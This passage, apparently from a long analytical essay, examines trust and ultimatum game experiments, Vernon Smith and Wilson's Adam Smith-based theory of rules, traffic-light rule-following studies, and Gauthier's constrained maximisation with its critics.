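The researchers wondered whether Person 2 was less willing to reward a pass because she always made the last move in this game, whatever Person 1 did. To test this, they ran a control game that also gave her the last move but didn't let her punish, and 11 of 14 second movers shared. They concluded that the option to punish, rather than the extra move, had this effect. They thought it interfered with how Person 2 read Person 1's motives. This could happen because a first mover who might lose $2 by not passing has a selfish reason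 to pass, which makes his pass look a little less like a gift.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the 2013 draft suggests. The draft reports a two-sided p-value of 0.027 for the difference between 11 of 14 and 4 of 10, but that is the one-sided value. The two-sided value, which allows for a difference in either direction, is about 0.055. An exact test, which is more suitable for 24 people, gives about 0.09. The two games were also run in separate series of sessions, so players weren't randomly assigned between them and the two groups may not have been comparable.

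Sharing rates across all five games also vary about as much as one would expect by chance if the true rate were the same in each (p ≈ 0.33), and so do passing rates (p ≈ 0.25). Real differences could exist, but the groups were too small to establish them.

The option to punish hurtful acts might obscure trust in a similar way. Suppose Person 1 passes when he can take $38 from Person 2 if she keeps the money. He may trust her, or he may be relying on the threat. Vernon Smith and Wilson (2017), in the published version of *Sentiments, Conduct, and Trust in the Laboratory*, point out that she may doubt his trust even if he would have passed without the threat. If so, the option would make passing safer for him but less likely to earn a reward.

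In the game with only this option, passing rose from 55% to 64% and sharing fell from 67% to 56%. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but neither is close to statistically significant. The game with both kinds of punishment doesn't fit the explanation very well either, because second movers shared slightly more often there than in the baseline. Vernon Smith and Wilson say that making the options symmetrical restored the original pattern. But if each option makes the intention behind a pass harder to judge, it isn't clear why having both should make it easy again.

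Other experiments provide better support. Vernon Smith and Wilson cite Fehr and Rockenbach, who found that cooperation fell when first movers threatened punishment in advance, and Fehr and List, who found that the option to punish made both chief executives and students less trustworthy. The effect on first movers seems to depend on whom they face. In the trust game of *Why Trust Out-Groups?*, some players came from groups whose members had to share and exchange with each other, and others came from groups without this requirement. The chance to punish increased trust only when a first mover from a group without the requirement faced someone from a group with it.

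### The ultimatum game as extortion

The ultimatum game seems to contradict Adam Smith's claim that failure to help earns no punishment. An experimenter pairs two people at random and gives them a sum to divide, say $10. The Proposer offers a division, and the Responder accepts or rejects it. If the Responder rejects it, both get nothing. By backward induction, the Responder should accept any positive amount, so the Proposer should offer $1 and keep $9.

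According to Vernon Smith and Wilson, Proposers offer about 45% of the money on average, and Responders reject offers of $1 very often and offers of $3 fairly often. A Responder who rejects $2 gives up that money to deprive the Proposer of $8. She appears to be punishing him for not being generous.

Vernon Smith and Wilson argue that the ultimatum game isn't about generosity because nobody in it acts freely. The players come to the laboratory without knowing what they will do there, and no one asks whether they want to play this game. The Proposer must make his offer under the threat of a veto. If he offers $5, he may be giving in to the threat, so his offer doesn't count as beneficence and the Responder has no reason to be grateful for it. Smith and Wilson call this an "extortion game" and borrow Daniel Ellsberg's 1956 phrase "reluctant duelists" for players who would stay out of a game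 if they could.

This explains why a generous offer may not be a kindness, but not why Responders reject low ones. Vernon Smith and Wilson suggest that they do so out of resentment, which a Proposer provokes by trying to take too much of the windfall. This treats a low offer as a hurt. But a Responder who gets $2 is $2 richer than when she arrived, so the offer hurts her only if she was entitled to more. As in the trust game, we need a rule about who is owed what, as well as the payoffs, to tell whether she was hurt.

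An experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher separated intentions from compulsion. Proposers had 10 points to divide and could choose between only two offers, one of which was always to keep 8 and give 2. Responders rejected the 8–2 division 44% of the time when the other offer was an equal split, compared with 18% when both offers were 8–2 and the Proposer had no real choice.

Vernon Smith and Wilson say that the 18% who rejected the offer were expressing a dislike of the game itself, since the Proposer had treated them as well as the rules allowed. That may be right, but Responders were equally unable to refuse the game when the Proposer could have offered an equal split, and 44% of them rejected the offer. The difference is evidence that Responders judge a Proposer by the alternative the Proposer turned down. It also suggests that being made to play accounts for less than half of the rejections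 when an equal split was available.

People respond differently to ultimatum offers in other settings. Salmon and Bart Wilson ran auctions in which a seller sold one item to the highest bidder and then made a take-it-or-leave-it offer of an identical item to the runner-up. With two bidders, buyers rejected only 12 of 273 offers, and their median profit from the offers they accepted was 61 cents. Pecorino and Van Boening presented the game as an attempt to settle a lawsuit, in which settling saved the two sides $1.50 in trial costs. The median defendant offered the plaintiff 12 cents of the saving, compared with 75 cents in an ordinary ultimatum game over $1.50. Plaintiffs rejected 23% of offers of 25 cents or less, while Responders in the ordinary game rejected every offer that low.

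Vernon Smith and Wilson say that people see these situations as matters of prudence, in which nobody expects a gift. This is plausible, and it shows that the same ultimatum can mean different things. But the litigants had no more choice about playing than people in the ordinary game, so their behaviour can't be evidence that voluntary play makes the difference.

### Making the ultimatum game voluntary

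Vernon Smith and Wilson (2018), in *Equilibrium play in voluntary ultimatum games*, tried to test that directly by letting the Responder opt out of the game. If she opted out, each player got $1. If she played, the Proposer could offer either an equal split of $24 or $2 for her and $22 for himself. Smith and Wilson report "far higher rates of equilibrium play" than earlier experiments had found.

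In the 2017 working paper, 45 of 48 Responders chose to play. Eighteen of their 45 Proposers (40%) made the $2 offer, and 11 of the 18 Responders who received it (61%) accepted. Other experimenters had found that Responders rejected offers of 10% to 12.5% about 80% of the time, so a rejection rate of 39% for an offer of only 8% looked low.

In a second game, the Proposer could again split $24 equally, or he could double the total and offer the Responder $13 while keeping $35. Of 49 Responders, 45 chose to play. Thirty-four Proposers (76%) chose the unequal division, and 32 of the 34 Responders accepted it. This was also the equilibrium, but it gave the Responder a dollar more than the equal split would have. She had much less to resent than someone offered $2 out of $24, whether or not she had chosen to play.

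The design has other problems as a test of the extortion argument. Only the Responder could opt out, so the Proposer, whom the veto threatens, still had no choice about playing. The Responder's own freedom was rather limited, since she had to choose between $1 and a game in which she could be sure of at least $2. Above all, Vernon Smith and Wilson compared their results with those of other experimenters, who had used different offers and different people, instead of running the standard game themselves with the same payoffs and the same kind of students.

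In a comment on the 2018 article *Equilibrium play in voluntary ultimatum games*, Brooksby, Meyer and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison by running both the voluntary game and a matching standard one. Equilibrium play was no more common in the voluntary game, and they found "no support" for the article's main conclusion. Vernon Smith co-wrote the comment.

The new result removes the main evidence that Responders reject low offers because they never agreed to play. Responders pay to punish Proposers who keep too much, and they do so about as readily when they could have declined to play. Anyone who thinks people don't punish a mere failure to help therefore has to explain why a low offer is worse than that, which depends on what the players have learned to expect from someone dividing a windfall. The result doesn't show that people ignore intentions, and it doesn't affect the forced-trust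 experiment.

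## How rules of conduct are learned and internalised

Adam Smith begins his account of moral learning by asking readers to imagine someone who grows up without any contact with other people. The things that pleased or hurt this person "would occupy his whole attention". He could no more ask whether his conduct was proper than whether his face was beautiful, because he would have no mirror for either.

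Other people act as a mirror, because their faces and behaviour show a person whether they go along with what he does. In Vernon Smith's account of Adam Smith, we judge our neighbours first and ourselves afterwards. A girl who resents her brother for eating all the strawberries later sees the same resentment on his face when she does it, and can connect the two. She knows without being told that he likes strawberries, and she couldn't make sense of his anger without this common knowledge of self-interest.

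People then notice what they and others approve of in many particular cases, and from these cases they arrive at general rules. Adam Smith says this happens "insensibly", without anyone designing the rules. He warns against mistaking the purpose a rule serves for its cause, because we are apt to suppose that somebody reasoned out a rule that serves society well.

If approval comes first and the rules summarise it, the rules can't explain the earliest approvals. Adam Smith traces those to feelings such as gratitude and resentment, and to our ability to imagine ourselves in another person's place. So the mechanism requires these feelings as well as knowledge of who gains and who loses, because without them people would have no approvals to generalise into rules.

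A person who has learned all this becomes, in a sense, two people, one who acts and one who judges. The judge is the impartial spectator, which Vernon Smith and Wilson compare to a neutral referee who decides whether a move was fair or foul under the rules of the game, not whether the final score was equal. They distinguish the spectator from conscience, which in Adam Smith's usage is our awareness of having followed or defied the spectator's verdict.

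People judge their own conduct worst just before they act, when it matters most, because they want something too much to be impartial. Afterwards they can see more clearly, but by then the matter seems unimportant, so they feel some regret and do the same thing again. Adam Smith thought this self-deceit was the source of "half the disorders of human life", and his remedy was general rules. People form these rules mostly by watching others, when they have nothing at stake, so the rules are less biased than a judgement made in the moment. A second mover with a settled rule against exploiting people who trust her doesn't have to decide, with $40 in front of her, whether this case is an exception.

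### Praise and praiseworthiness

Adam Smith says that people want both to be praised and to be praiseworthy, which means deserving praise even if nobody gives it. He treats the two desires as connected but partly independent. People get little pleasure from praise they know is mistaken, and they take satisfaction in having behaved well even when they expect no one to find out. The same goes for blame and blameworthiness.

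A person who wants to deserve praise has a reason to keep a rule even when she is alone, and if she does, she has internalised it. A person who wants only to receive praise will keep the rule while somebody is watching, so the two behave identically in any experiment where the experimenter can see what they do.

Rules also differ in precision. The rules of justice are exact. If you borrowed $10 and promised to return it on Friday, any onlooker can tell whether you did. Adam Smith calls the rules of the other virtues, including beneficence, "loose, vague, and indeterminate". A friend who looked after you through an illness has a claim on your gratitude, but no rule specifies how much you owe her or when. Such rules give a general idea of what to aim at, and people have to work out the rest from experience.

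Vernon Smith and Wilson put the trust game mostly under the loose rules, so they make no specific prediction about it. They reply that a critic who demands one must first supply a precise set of rules for the game. But they are the ones proposing that rules explain the behaviour, so it seems that they should supply the rules. It is also debatable whether the loose rules are the right ones. Vernon Smith and Wilson say in the same article that someone whose trust you exploit has just cause for resentment, which makes keeping the $40 look more like an injustice than a lack of generosity.

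### A formula for players with a past

Vernon Smith and Wilson turn this account into a formula by revising a standard one, which they take from the economist Joel Sobel. In the standard version, a player chooses the action that makes Z as large as possible:

Z = (1 − d)u(x) + dV[H(x)]

- x lists what each player chooses in the current round.
- u(x) is the player's own utility from the outcome of that round.
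- H(x) is the history of play, which the current choices extend.
- V is the value to the player of continuing the relationship from that history.
- d, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the player gives to the future.

In a repeated game, a second mover who keeps the $40 gains in u but may lose in V, because her partner may stop trusting her. If she plays only once with a stranger, V is zero, so she maximises (1 − d)u(x). Since 1 − d is positive, this is the same as maximising u, and she takes the $40.

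Vernon Smith and Wilson replace Z with S:

S = (1 − d)U[x | H(0)] + dW[H(x)]

H(0) is the social history a player brings with her, which is what her life among other people has taught her by the time she has read the instructions. U is the value she places on acting as she does, given that history. U still depends on money, but also on whether the impartial spectator would approve of her taking it. W is the value of continuing, which depends on both players' payoffs and the conduct she expects from each of them.

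When the game is played once, W is zero, just as V was. This leaves (1 − d)U[x | H(0)], which still depends on H(0), what the players learned before they met. S would reduce to Z only if U were the same as u, which Vernon Smith and Wilson say would be true only of someone without any socialisation, like Adam Smith's solitary person. In S, history changes how players value the action itself, whereas in the standard theory it changes only what they expect from each other.

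A footnote in the same article divides the value of an action into parts:

value = α·PR + β·PR·PW + γ·PW + δ

PR is 1 if the action earns praise and 0 if it doesn't, and PW is 1 if the action is praiseworthy and 0 if it isn't. The weights α and γ give the value of each alone, β adds value when both occur, and δ is self-love, which depends only on the player's own payoff. All four can change with the circumstances.

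Suppose that δ is the number of dollars Person 2 takes, and that sharing is praiseworthy and is praised, while keeping is neither. Keeping is worth 40 to her and sharing is worth 25 + α + β + γ, so she shares if α + β + γ is more than 15. If nobody can ever praise her, PR is zero and she shares only if γ alone is more than 15. An experiment that hides her choice from everyone therefore gives some idea of how large γ is.

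Vernon Smith and Wilson insist that the satisfaction of behaving properly is not a kind of utility. But in a footnote they add it to self-love, which makes sense only if the two have a common scale. The formula for S also doesn't specify how to observe a person's social history, how that history determines U, or which rule applies when two conflict. Since U could take any form, S can accommodate any choice in a one-shot game, and since S includes Z as a special case, it can never fit the data worse than Z does. To test S, an experimenter needs a measure of people's respect for rules that doesn't come from the game itself.

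One experiment, reported by Vernon Smith and Wilson, comes close to measuring H(0), or at least to observing people's histories change. Rigdon and colleagues had people play the $20 trust game for 20 rounds with changing partners. In some sessions they paired players at random. In others they paired the most cooperative first mover with the most cooperative second mover, the second most cooperative with the second most cooperative, and so on, without telling the players. First movers in the sorted sessions passed 1.05 times as often as those in the random sessions during the first five rounds, and 1.94 times as often during the last five. The ratio for sharing by second movers rose from 1.10 to 1.63.

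A player's first choice also predicted how they behaved in the remaining 19 rounds, which fits the idea that people arrive with different histories. The growing gap shows that people respond to how the people they play with behave. But a selfish first mover who discovers that passing earns more would also pass more often, so the experiment doesn't show that players were learning a rule.

### Measuring respect for rules at a red light

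Kimbrough and Vostroknutov devised a separate measure in *Norms Make Preferences Social* (2015; journal version 2016). Each participant controls a stick figure walking across a computer screen past five red traffic lights. The figure stops at each light, which turns green after five seconds, but the participant can press a button to walk on at any time. Participants start with €8 and lose €0.08 for every second the task takes. Walking costs everyone about €2, and waiting at all five lights costs another €2. The instructions include the sentence "The rule is to wait at each stop light until it turns green."

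Although breaking the rule hurts nobody and carries no penalty, 62.5% of participants waited at every red light. Models of social preferences predict that everyone will walk, because someone who cares about other people's payoffs has no more reason to wait than someone who is purely selfish. When the instructions left out the rule, only 12.5% waited that long, though this version had just 48 participants. They still waited 10.4 seconds on average, compared with 22.5 seconds when the instructions stated the rule. Stating the rule therefore accounts for a little over half of the waiting, and the habit of stopping at red lights may explain some of the rest.

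Kimbrough and Vostroknutov use waiting time to estimate a person's norm sensitivity, φ. Their model is easiest to follow in the dictator game, where one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Let the sum be 2, let x be the amount the dictator keeps, and suppose the norm is to split equally. Her utility is

U(x) = x − φg(|x − 1|)

where |x − 1| is how far she departs from the equal split and g is a cost that rises faster and faster as the departure grows. If g is the square of the departure, for example, she does best to keep 1 + 1/(2φ), up to the full 2. With φ at 0.5 or below she keeps everything, with φ at 1 she keeps 1.5, and with φ at 5 she keeps 1.1.

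If the norm changes, the same person behaves differently. For example, when dictators have earned the money, the norm may allow them to keep it all, and then people with both high and low φ will keep it. Other people's payoffs don't appear in the formula. Still, it is a utility function that includes a norm, which is closer to conventional economics than Vernon Smith and Wilson would like.

### Do people who wait at red lights cooperate?

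In the public goods game, four players each received 50 tokens a round for ten rounds. Every token put into the group account returned half a token to each player. For some groups, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov secretly sorted players by waiting time. They split every eight people into one group of the four who had waited longest and another of the remaining four.

| Groups | Contribution in round 1 | Contribution in round 10 |
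|---|---|---|
| Sorted, longer waiting times | 58% | 64% |
| Sorted, shorter waiting times | 58% | 29% |
| Unsorted, traffic lights before the game | 60% | 43% |
| Unsorted, traffic lights after the game | 60% | 41% |

The sorted groups contributed similar amounts at first but very different amounts by the end. In the unsorted groups, people who had waited longer contributed no more than anyone else. The task therefore probably doesn't just identify altruists, who should give more in any group. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov conclude that the norm is to contribute as long as others do. Rule-followers would then keep contributing among themselves but stop in mixed groups.

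That explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result, and their direct evidence for it is modest. In the unsorted groups, people who had waited longer adjusted their contributions more in response to what others had given in the previous round (p = 0.078). Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, cite separate work in which rule-followers were more likely to be conditional cooperators.

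The other games gave weaker results. In a trust game, the first mover could send any part of 80 tokens, and the experimenter tripled the amount sent. First movers in all the sorted groups sent similar amounts. Second movers in the rule-following groups returned more, enough for first movers roughly to break even, while first movers in the other groups lost money. The p-value for this difference is 0.068 in the main regression. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov explain the similar amounts sent by noting that even a first mover with no respect for norms may send money if he expects the other player to respect them.

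Among the 67 dictators, those who had waited longer gave somewhat more. The correlation was only 0.19, and the reported p-value of 0.061 matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives about 0.12. In the ultimatum game, waiting time made little difference to offers, but rule-followers required larger ones before accepting. One would expect this if they think they ought to reject unfair offers, since respecting a norm doesn't always mean being nice to people.

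These results depend on what the norm is in each game. To check the norms they had assumed, Kimbrough and Vostroknutov later asked 205 other people to rate how socially appropriate each possible choice was, and paid them if their answer matched the most common one in their session. The ratings largely agreed with the assumed norms. Together, the experiments suggest that respect for rules carries over from one setting to another, but waiting at a red light is a rather imprecise guide to how a particular person will treat others. This is partly because more than half of the participants obeyed at every light, so the task doesn't show how they differ.

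### When nobody can see

The experimenter had written the rule and could see who waited at the lights, so some participants may have waited to please the experimenter. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov accept this, and argue that wanting to do what an experimenter expects is a kind of sensitivity to norms. It may be, but people who follow a rule only to please an onlooker have not internalised it.

Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo ran a simpler version online, with one light and a starting sum that fell by one unit a second. They tested 14,034 people across all their experiments. Participants acted alone and anonymously, and following the rule cost them about half of what they could have earned. In the basic version 70% followed it, compared with 58% when participants first had to answer questions about how the payments worked. Replacing the traffic light with an abstract grey area and a cross made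 little difference, and 60% followed the rule.

The experimenters also ran the task in a laboratory with 103 students whose identities they knew, and 60% followed the rule. Among online participants who had answered the same sort of questions, 58% did, so being identifiable doesn't seem to be the main reason people comply. The comparison is imperfect, because students in Nottingham differ from online workers, and online workers may still worry about the person who approves their payment.

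Gächter and colleagues list several replications in which 53% to 60% of participants followed the rule. In a related task, the rule was to put balls in the less profitable of two buckets. When the same people did the task twice, a month apart, compliance rates were 60.8% and 62.2%. These studies show that compliance is common and fairly stable, but most don't test whether it predicts how people treat each other.

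Even when alone, a person may follow a rule because of what others expect. Gächter and colleagues distinguish intrinsic respect for a rule, which holds whatever others do or think, from a wish to meet social expectations. The Boar, a student newspaper, reports in *One in four people will always follow rules* (2025) that one in four people follow the rule unconditionally. If that second-hand figure is right, fewer than half of those who complied did so regardless of what they thought others did or approved of. In the University of Amsterdam's *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025), Molleman mentions both "a sincere belief in the legitimacy of rules" and a desire to do what others expect.

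Adam Smith would probably not have found it odd for someone to care about others' expectations when they can't see her, because his impartial spectator starts as other people's approval and only later becomes her own judge. Gächter and colleagues found that people prone to shame were more likely to follow the rule, which fits Smith's remark that we dread deserving blame even when nobody blames us. People can also unlearn a rule, or at least stop applying it. In *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*, Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025) found that seeing others break a rule leads people to break it themselves.

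In the trust game, hiding choices from the experimenter seems to matter much more. Vernon Smith and Wilson compare second movers whose choices the experimenter could identify with second movers in Cox and Deck's private version. In the first group, 8 of 25 kept the $40 and the other 68% shared. In the private version, 10 of 14 kept it and 29% shared. An exact test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.02.

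Vernon Smith and Wilson credit both figures to Cox and Deck, but Cox and Deck's own baseline seems to have had only 13 second movers, 5 of whom kept the money. Adding the 3 of 12 who kept it in McCabe and Vernon Smith's earlier experiment gives exactly 8 of 25, so the comparison probably pools two studies. With Cox and Deck's baseline alone, the p-value is about 0.13. An earlier draft of their study reports a similar result at half the stakes, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the size of the effect is still quite uncertain.

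Taken at face value, the figures suggest that about four in ten of those who shared would have done so unseen, and that the rest cared what the experimenter would think. In the footnote's formula, γ alone was enough for the first group, while the others also needed α or β. The true rate of sharing in private could be from about 8% to 58%, since only 14 people had the choice. Some of those who shared in private may have acted out of affection for strangers, in which case even fewer were following an internalised rule.

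Vernon Smith and Wilson give two explanations for the drop. The first is that private sharing is praiseworthy but nobody can praise it, so it brings less satisfaction than sharing that others can praise. This fits Adam Smith's account well. The second is that privacy leads more people's impartial spectators to approve of keeping the money. This fits his account less well, because the spectator is supposed to judge us as others would "if they knew all". If hiding an act could make it proper, praiseworthiness would differ little from praise. The elaborate procedure may also have led players to think that the experimenter expected them to be selfish.

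First movers passed just as often in private, even though passing earned them less on average than not passing. Only 4 of 14 second movers shared, so a pass returned an average of $4.29 instead of a certain $10. Vernon Smith and Wilson leave open why first movers didn't expect this. The first movers may have failed to imagine how privacy would affect someone else, but their own willingness to pass doesn't seem to have been meant to impress the experimenter.

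A majority of people obey a pointless rule about a traffic light when they are alone, while most second movers keep a stranger's money when nobody can identify them. Cost may explain part of the difference, since waiting at the lights cost at most €2 in the original task and sharing costs $15. The traffic-light rule is also written on the screen and leaves no doubt about what counts as a breach, which may explain another part. No one tells Person 2 to share, so she has to recognise for herself that a rule about returning kindness applies, and a loose rule makes it easier for her to decide that it doesn't.

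## Why keep a rule when breaking it pays

A second mover who has learned to return kindness may still notice, with $40 in front of her, that doing so will cost her $15. Adam Smith's account of moral learning explains how she came to have the rule, but not whether she has any reason to keep it when she would gain by breaking it and nobody would find out.

David Hume raised this problem in 1751 in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. He imagined a "sensible knave" who agrees that honesty is generally the best policy, but thinks the wisest person is one who "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions". The knave pays his debts and keeps his promises when people are watching, because he needs them to trust him. In the trust game, he might well share if Person 1 knew his name, but he would keep the $40 if the payments were private.

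Hume admitted that he could offer little to convince someone who really thought this way. He wrote that a man who feels no reluctance at the thought of villainy has "lost a considerable motive to virtue". He added that knaves often overestimate their cunning and are ruined, though a careful knave may avoid this. He also said that they lack the satisfaction of a clear conscience, but a thorough knave won't care about that.

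Everyone in Vernon Smith's account prefers more money to less, but only the knave acts on this preference whenever it's safe. Philosophers and economists have tried to work out whether someone who thinks only of his own gain could have a reason to become a different sort of person.

### A disposition that others can see

Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, tries to give the knave a reason for keeping the rule that the knave would accept. Gauthier's opponent is an older version of the knave, the "Foole" in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who thinks people should keep their agreements only when it benefits them. The test case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

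Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever earns him most, given what he expects others to do. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even though she could earn more by exploiting them. With everyone else she behaves like a straightforward maximiser, so exploiters can't count on her cooperation.

Esmaeili (2021) explains in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* that Gauthier has in mind someone who cooperates only when the outcome would be nearly fair and efficient. If she were known to accept any deal better than none, others would offer her very little.

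The Foole argues for straightforward maximisation. If the other person cooperates, exploiting that person benefits him more than cooperating, and if the other person doesn't, both dispositions lead to the same result. The Foole therefore seems to do better however likely he is to meet a cooperator.

Gauthier replies that this leaves out how other people respond to the Foole's disposition. If everyone's disposition were visible, constrained maximisers would refuse to cooperate with him, so he could never exploit them. They would earn the cooperative payoff from each other, while he would earn the lower payoff from everyone.

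Gauthier calls real people translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions "not with certainty, but as more than mere guesswork". Whether constrained maximisation leaves someone better off then depends on how often people judge each other correctly.

### How well people must read each other

Suppose that exploiting a cooperator pays 1, mutual cooperation pays u″, mutual defection pays u′, and a cooperator whom the other exploits gets 0. The numbers u″ and u′ lie between 0 and 1, with u″ the larger. As Esmaeili sets out, the calculation uses three probabilities:

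- p is the probability that constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and so cooperate.
- q is the probability that a constrained maximiser fails to recognise a straightforward maximiser who does recognise her, so that he exploits her.
- r is the probability that a randomly selected member of the population is a constrained maximiser.

Anyone can expect to earn u′ when nobody cooperates. With probability rp, a constrained maximiser meets another and they cooperate, which adds u″ − u′ to her payoff. With probability (1 − r)q, she meets a straightforward maximiser who exploits her, which costs her u′. Her expected payoff is therefore

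u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′

A straightforward maximiser can exploit someone with probability rq, which raises his payoff from u′ to 1. He can expect

u′ + rq(1 − u′)

Her payoff is the larger of the two when

rp(u″ − u′) > rq(1 − u′) + (1 − r)qu′

Dividing both sides by rq(u″ − u′) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > [(1 − u′)/(u″ − u′)] + [(1 − r)u′]/[r(u″ − u′)]

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second term reflects the losses that exploiters inflict on constrained maximisers, and it grows as constrained maximisers become rarer.

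For example, suppose u″ is 2/3, u′ is 1/3 and r is 1/2. The first term is then 2 and the second is 1, so p/q must exceed 3. If constrained maximisers recognise each other 60% of the time, they do better than straightforward maximisers as long as they are exploited in fewer than 20% of meetings between the two types. At 15%, constrained maximisers get an average utility of 0.408 and straightforward maximisers get 0.383. At 25%, the figures are 0.392 and 0.417, so the Foole does better.

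With these payoffs the condition simplifies to p/q > 1 + 1/r. The ratio p/q must exceed 11 if one person in ten is a constrained maximiser, and about 2.1 if nine in ten are. This shows when the disposition would be advantageous, but not that it is. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, points out that Gauthier relies on informal speculation about how translucent people are and how many of them are constrained maximisers.

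A similar calculation is simpler for the $10 trust game, because only the first mover has to judge the other player's disposition. A pass is worth an extra $15 to a second mover who shares and an extra $30 to one who keeps the money. Being disposed to share therefore pays only if first movers pass to sharers more than twice as often as they pass to keepers. First movers can't tell the two apart in the laboratory, where the players are anonymous. At the pooled passing rate of 47%, someone who always shares can expect $17.04 and someone who always keeps the money $24.08.

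So Gauthier's argument gives second movers in these experiments no reason to share, although two-thirds of them did. It could still explain why a disposition to share benefits them elsewhere.

Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, use a similar idea to explain cooperation. Their players believe that the other person may detect a switch to defection, perhaps by sensing guilt, and may respond to it. This assumption can reproduce many of the patterns found in experiments on games such as the prisoner's dilemma. It doesn't help much with Person 2 in the trust game, because Person 1 has already made his only move and couldn't respond even if he knew what she intended.

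### When everyone is choosing a disposition

In Gauthier's argument, the chooser takes other people's dispositions as fixed. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument may therefore apply only to one rational person joining a population of simple rule-followers. If the others are also choosing their dispositions, r depends on what they decide, and each person has to guess what everyone else will decide.

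The problem is easy to see with the same payoffs as before. Let p be 0.8 and q be 0.2. Each person's expected payoff then depends on whom they meet:

| Own disposition | Meets a constrained maximiser | Meets a straightforward maximiser |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Straightforward | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Constrained maximisers do better than straightforward maximisers only when they make up more than a third of the population. Everyone would be better off if all were constrained, but in a population of straightforward maximisers nobody has a reason to change alone. Gauthier accepts this in a passage that Sugden quotes, where he grants that constraint wouldn't be advantageous "in a world of Fooles", though a mostly just community would sustain itself.

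Sugden uses two footballers to illustrate the difficulty of choosing together. One can pass left or right, and the other must run to meet the ball, with no time to communicate. If both choose left they have a 10% chance of scoring, if both choose right they have an 11% chance, and otherwise they have none. Although right seems the obvious choice, a player who asks only what he should do, given what he expects of his teammate, has no decisive reason to choose it, because his teammate faces the same problem. They can solve it by asking what "we" should do.

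Sugden argues that constrained maximisation works in a similar way, except that people choose their joint plan by imagining a bargain between their separate interests. This reading makes better sense of Gauthier's theory but also makes it less ambitious, because the knave asks what *he* should do, and a theory that starts from what "we" should do already assumes that he thinks as a member of a team.

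### What holds a person to her commitment

The game theorist Ken Binmore objects that Gauthier assumes commitment instead of explaining it. Once a constrained maximiser has persuaded her partner that she will cooperate, defecting still pays her more, even if she has decided to be trustworthy. If she is free to defect, her partner needs a reason to believe that she won't. Otherwise, something must have removed the option, and Gauthier hasn't explained what.

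Sugden cites a 1993 essay by Binmore for the related charge that Gauthier contradicts the basic logic of game theory. He answers it by treating payoffs as a measure of what a person would prefer if no other player were involved. On that definition, payoffs don't dictate what she must choose in a game, so a rational person can cooperate without contradiction. Vernon Smith relies on much the same distinction when he says that people prefer more without always taking more. But Sugden's point shows only that a rational person could cooperate, and doesn't identify what would keep her cooperating.

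In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions can commit people to actions they would reject if they considered only their material interests. Person 2 might share, for example, because the guilt of keeping the $40 would bother her more than losing $15. If her feelings also show in her face or voice, others can recognise her as someone to trust. Anger can work the same way. The five first movers who paid $2 to punish a partner gained nothing by it, but people may hesitate to cheat someone with a temper.

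Frank's theory provides the mechanism that Binmore found missing, and it fits Adam Smith's view that feelings such as gratitude and resentment come before general rules. But imitation is a problem for the theory, because if looking honest earns people trust, a convincing faker can earn it too. When most people are honest, people have less reason to check carefully, which makes faking easier. Frank accepted that honest and dishonest people would probably coexist.

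His answer to the knave is also much like Hume's. A person who would feel guilty about keeping the money has a good reason to share it, because sharing spares her that guilt. This reason doesn't apply to someone who feels no guilt, and knowing that other people benefit from their guilt won't make him feel any.

### Good dispositions and bad acts

Even if constrained maximisation is a good disposition to have, it may not be rational to act on it every time. As MacIntosh outlines in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argues that it's rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who share it, because having it benefits you, and that once you have it, it's rational to act on it.

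The philosopher Derek Parfit gave an example that casts doubt on the second step. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so that threats no longer sway him. Taking the drug is sensible, but that doesn't make what he does under its influence sensible.

Gauthier can reply that a constrained maximiser isn't like the drugged man. According to Sugden, Gauthier insisted that his argument didn't depend on any weakness in the maximiser's reasoning. She understands her situation perfectly well, and she earns more by thinking as she does than she would by thinking like the Foole. A theory of rationality would be odd if it recommended a way of thinking that left people worse off by their own standards.

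Edward McClennen developed another reply in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Suppose Person 2 can tell Person 1 her plan before he moves, and he can tell whether she means it. If she expects to choose whatever looks best at the last moment, she knows she'll take the $40 and can't sincerely say that she'll share, so he ends the game and she gets $10. McClennen calls this approach sophisticated choice. A resolute chooser adopts the plan of sharing and carries it out because she has adopted it. She gets $25 without needing a drug or a guilty conscience.

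A critic will ask why Person 2 should stick to her plan to share when it has already led Person 1 to pass and she can now take $40. In later work, Gauthier proposed comparing the result of keeping an assurance with the result of never having given it. By that test she should share, because sharing gets her $25 and she would have had $10 without the assurance. The test doesn't require her to carry out every plan she makes. If she had threatened to hurt both of them and the threat had failed, carrying it out would leave her worse off than if she had never made it, so she should drop it.

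The critic thinks a rational person should evaluate the choice still open to her, while McClennen and Gauthier think she should evaluate the plan that choice belongs to. Comparing payoffs can't settle this disagreement, because $40 is the most she can get from her last move and $25 is the most she can get from a plan that Person 1 would believe.

In the anonymous game, though, Person 2 can't give an assurance and Person 1 can't observe her plan, so privately resolving to share won't make him more likely to pass. Without further reason to think that he expects strangers to be resolute, she has little to gain from being resolute.

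### Rules that pay on average

In *Rule-rationality versus act-rationality* (2008), the game theorist Robert Aumann proposes that people adopt rules that do best on average across many similar situations. In his account, they follow these rules even in unusual cases where the rules do badly. He calls this rule-rationality, in contrast to act-rationality, which means choosing the best act in each situation. He had already drawn the contrast in *Rationality and Bounded Rationality* (1995), a survey of ideas about the limits of rational choice.

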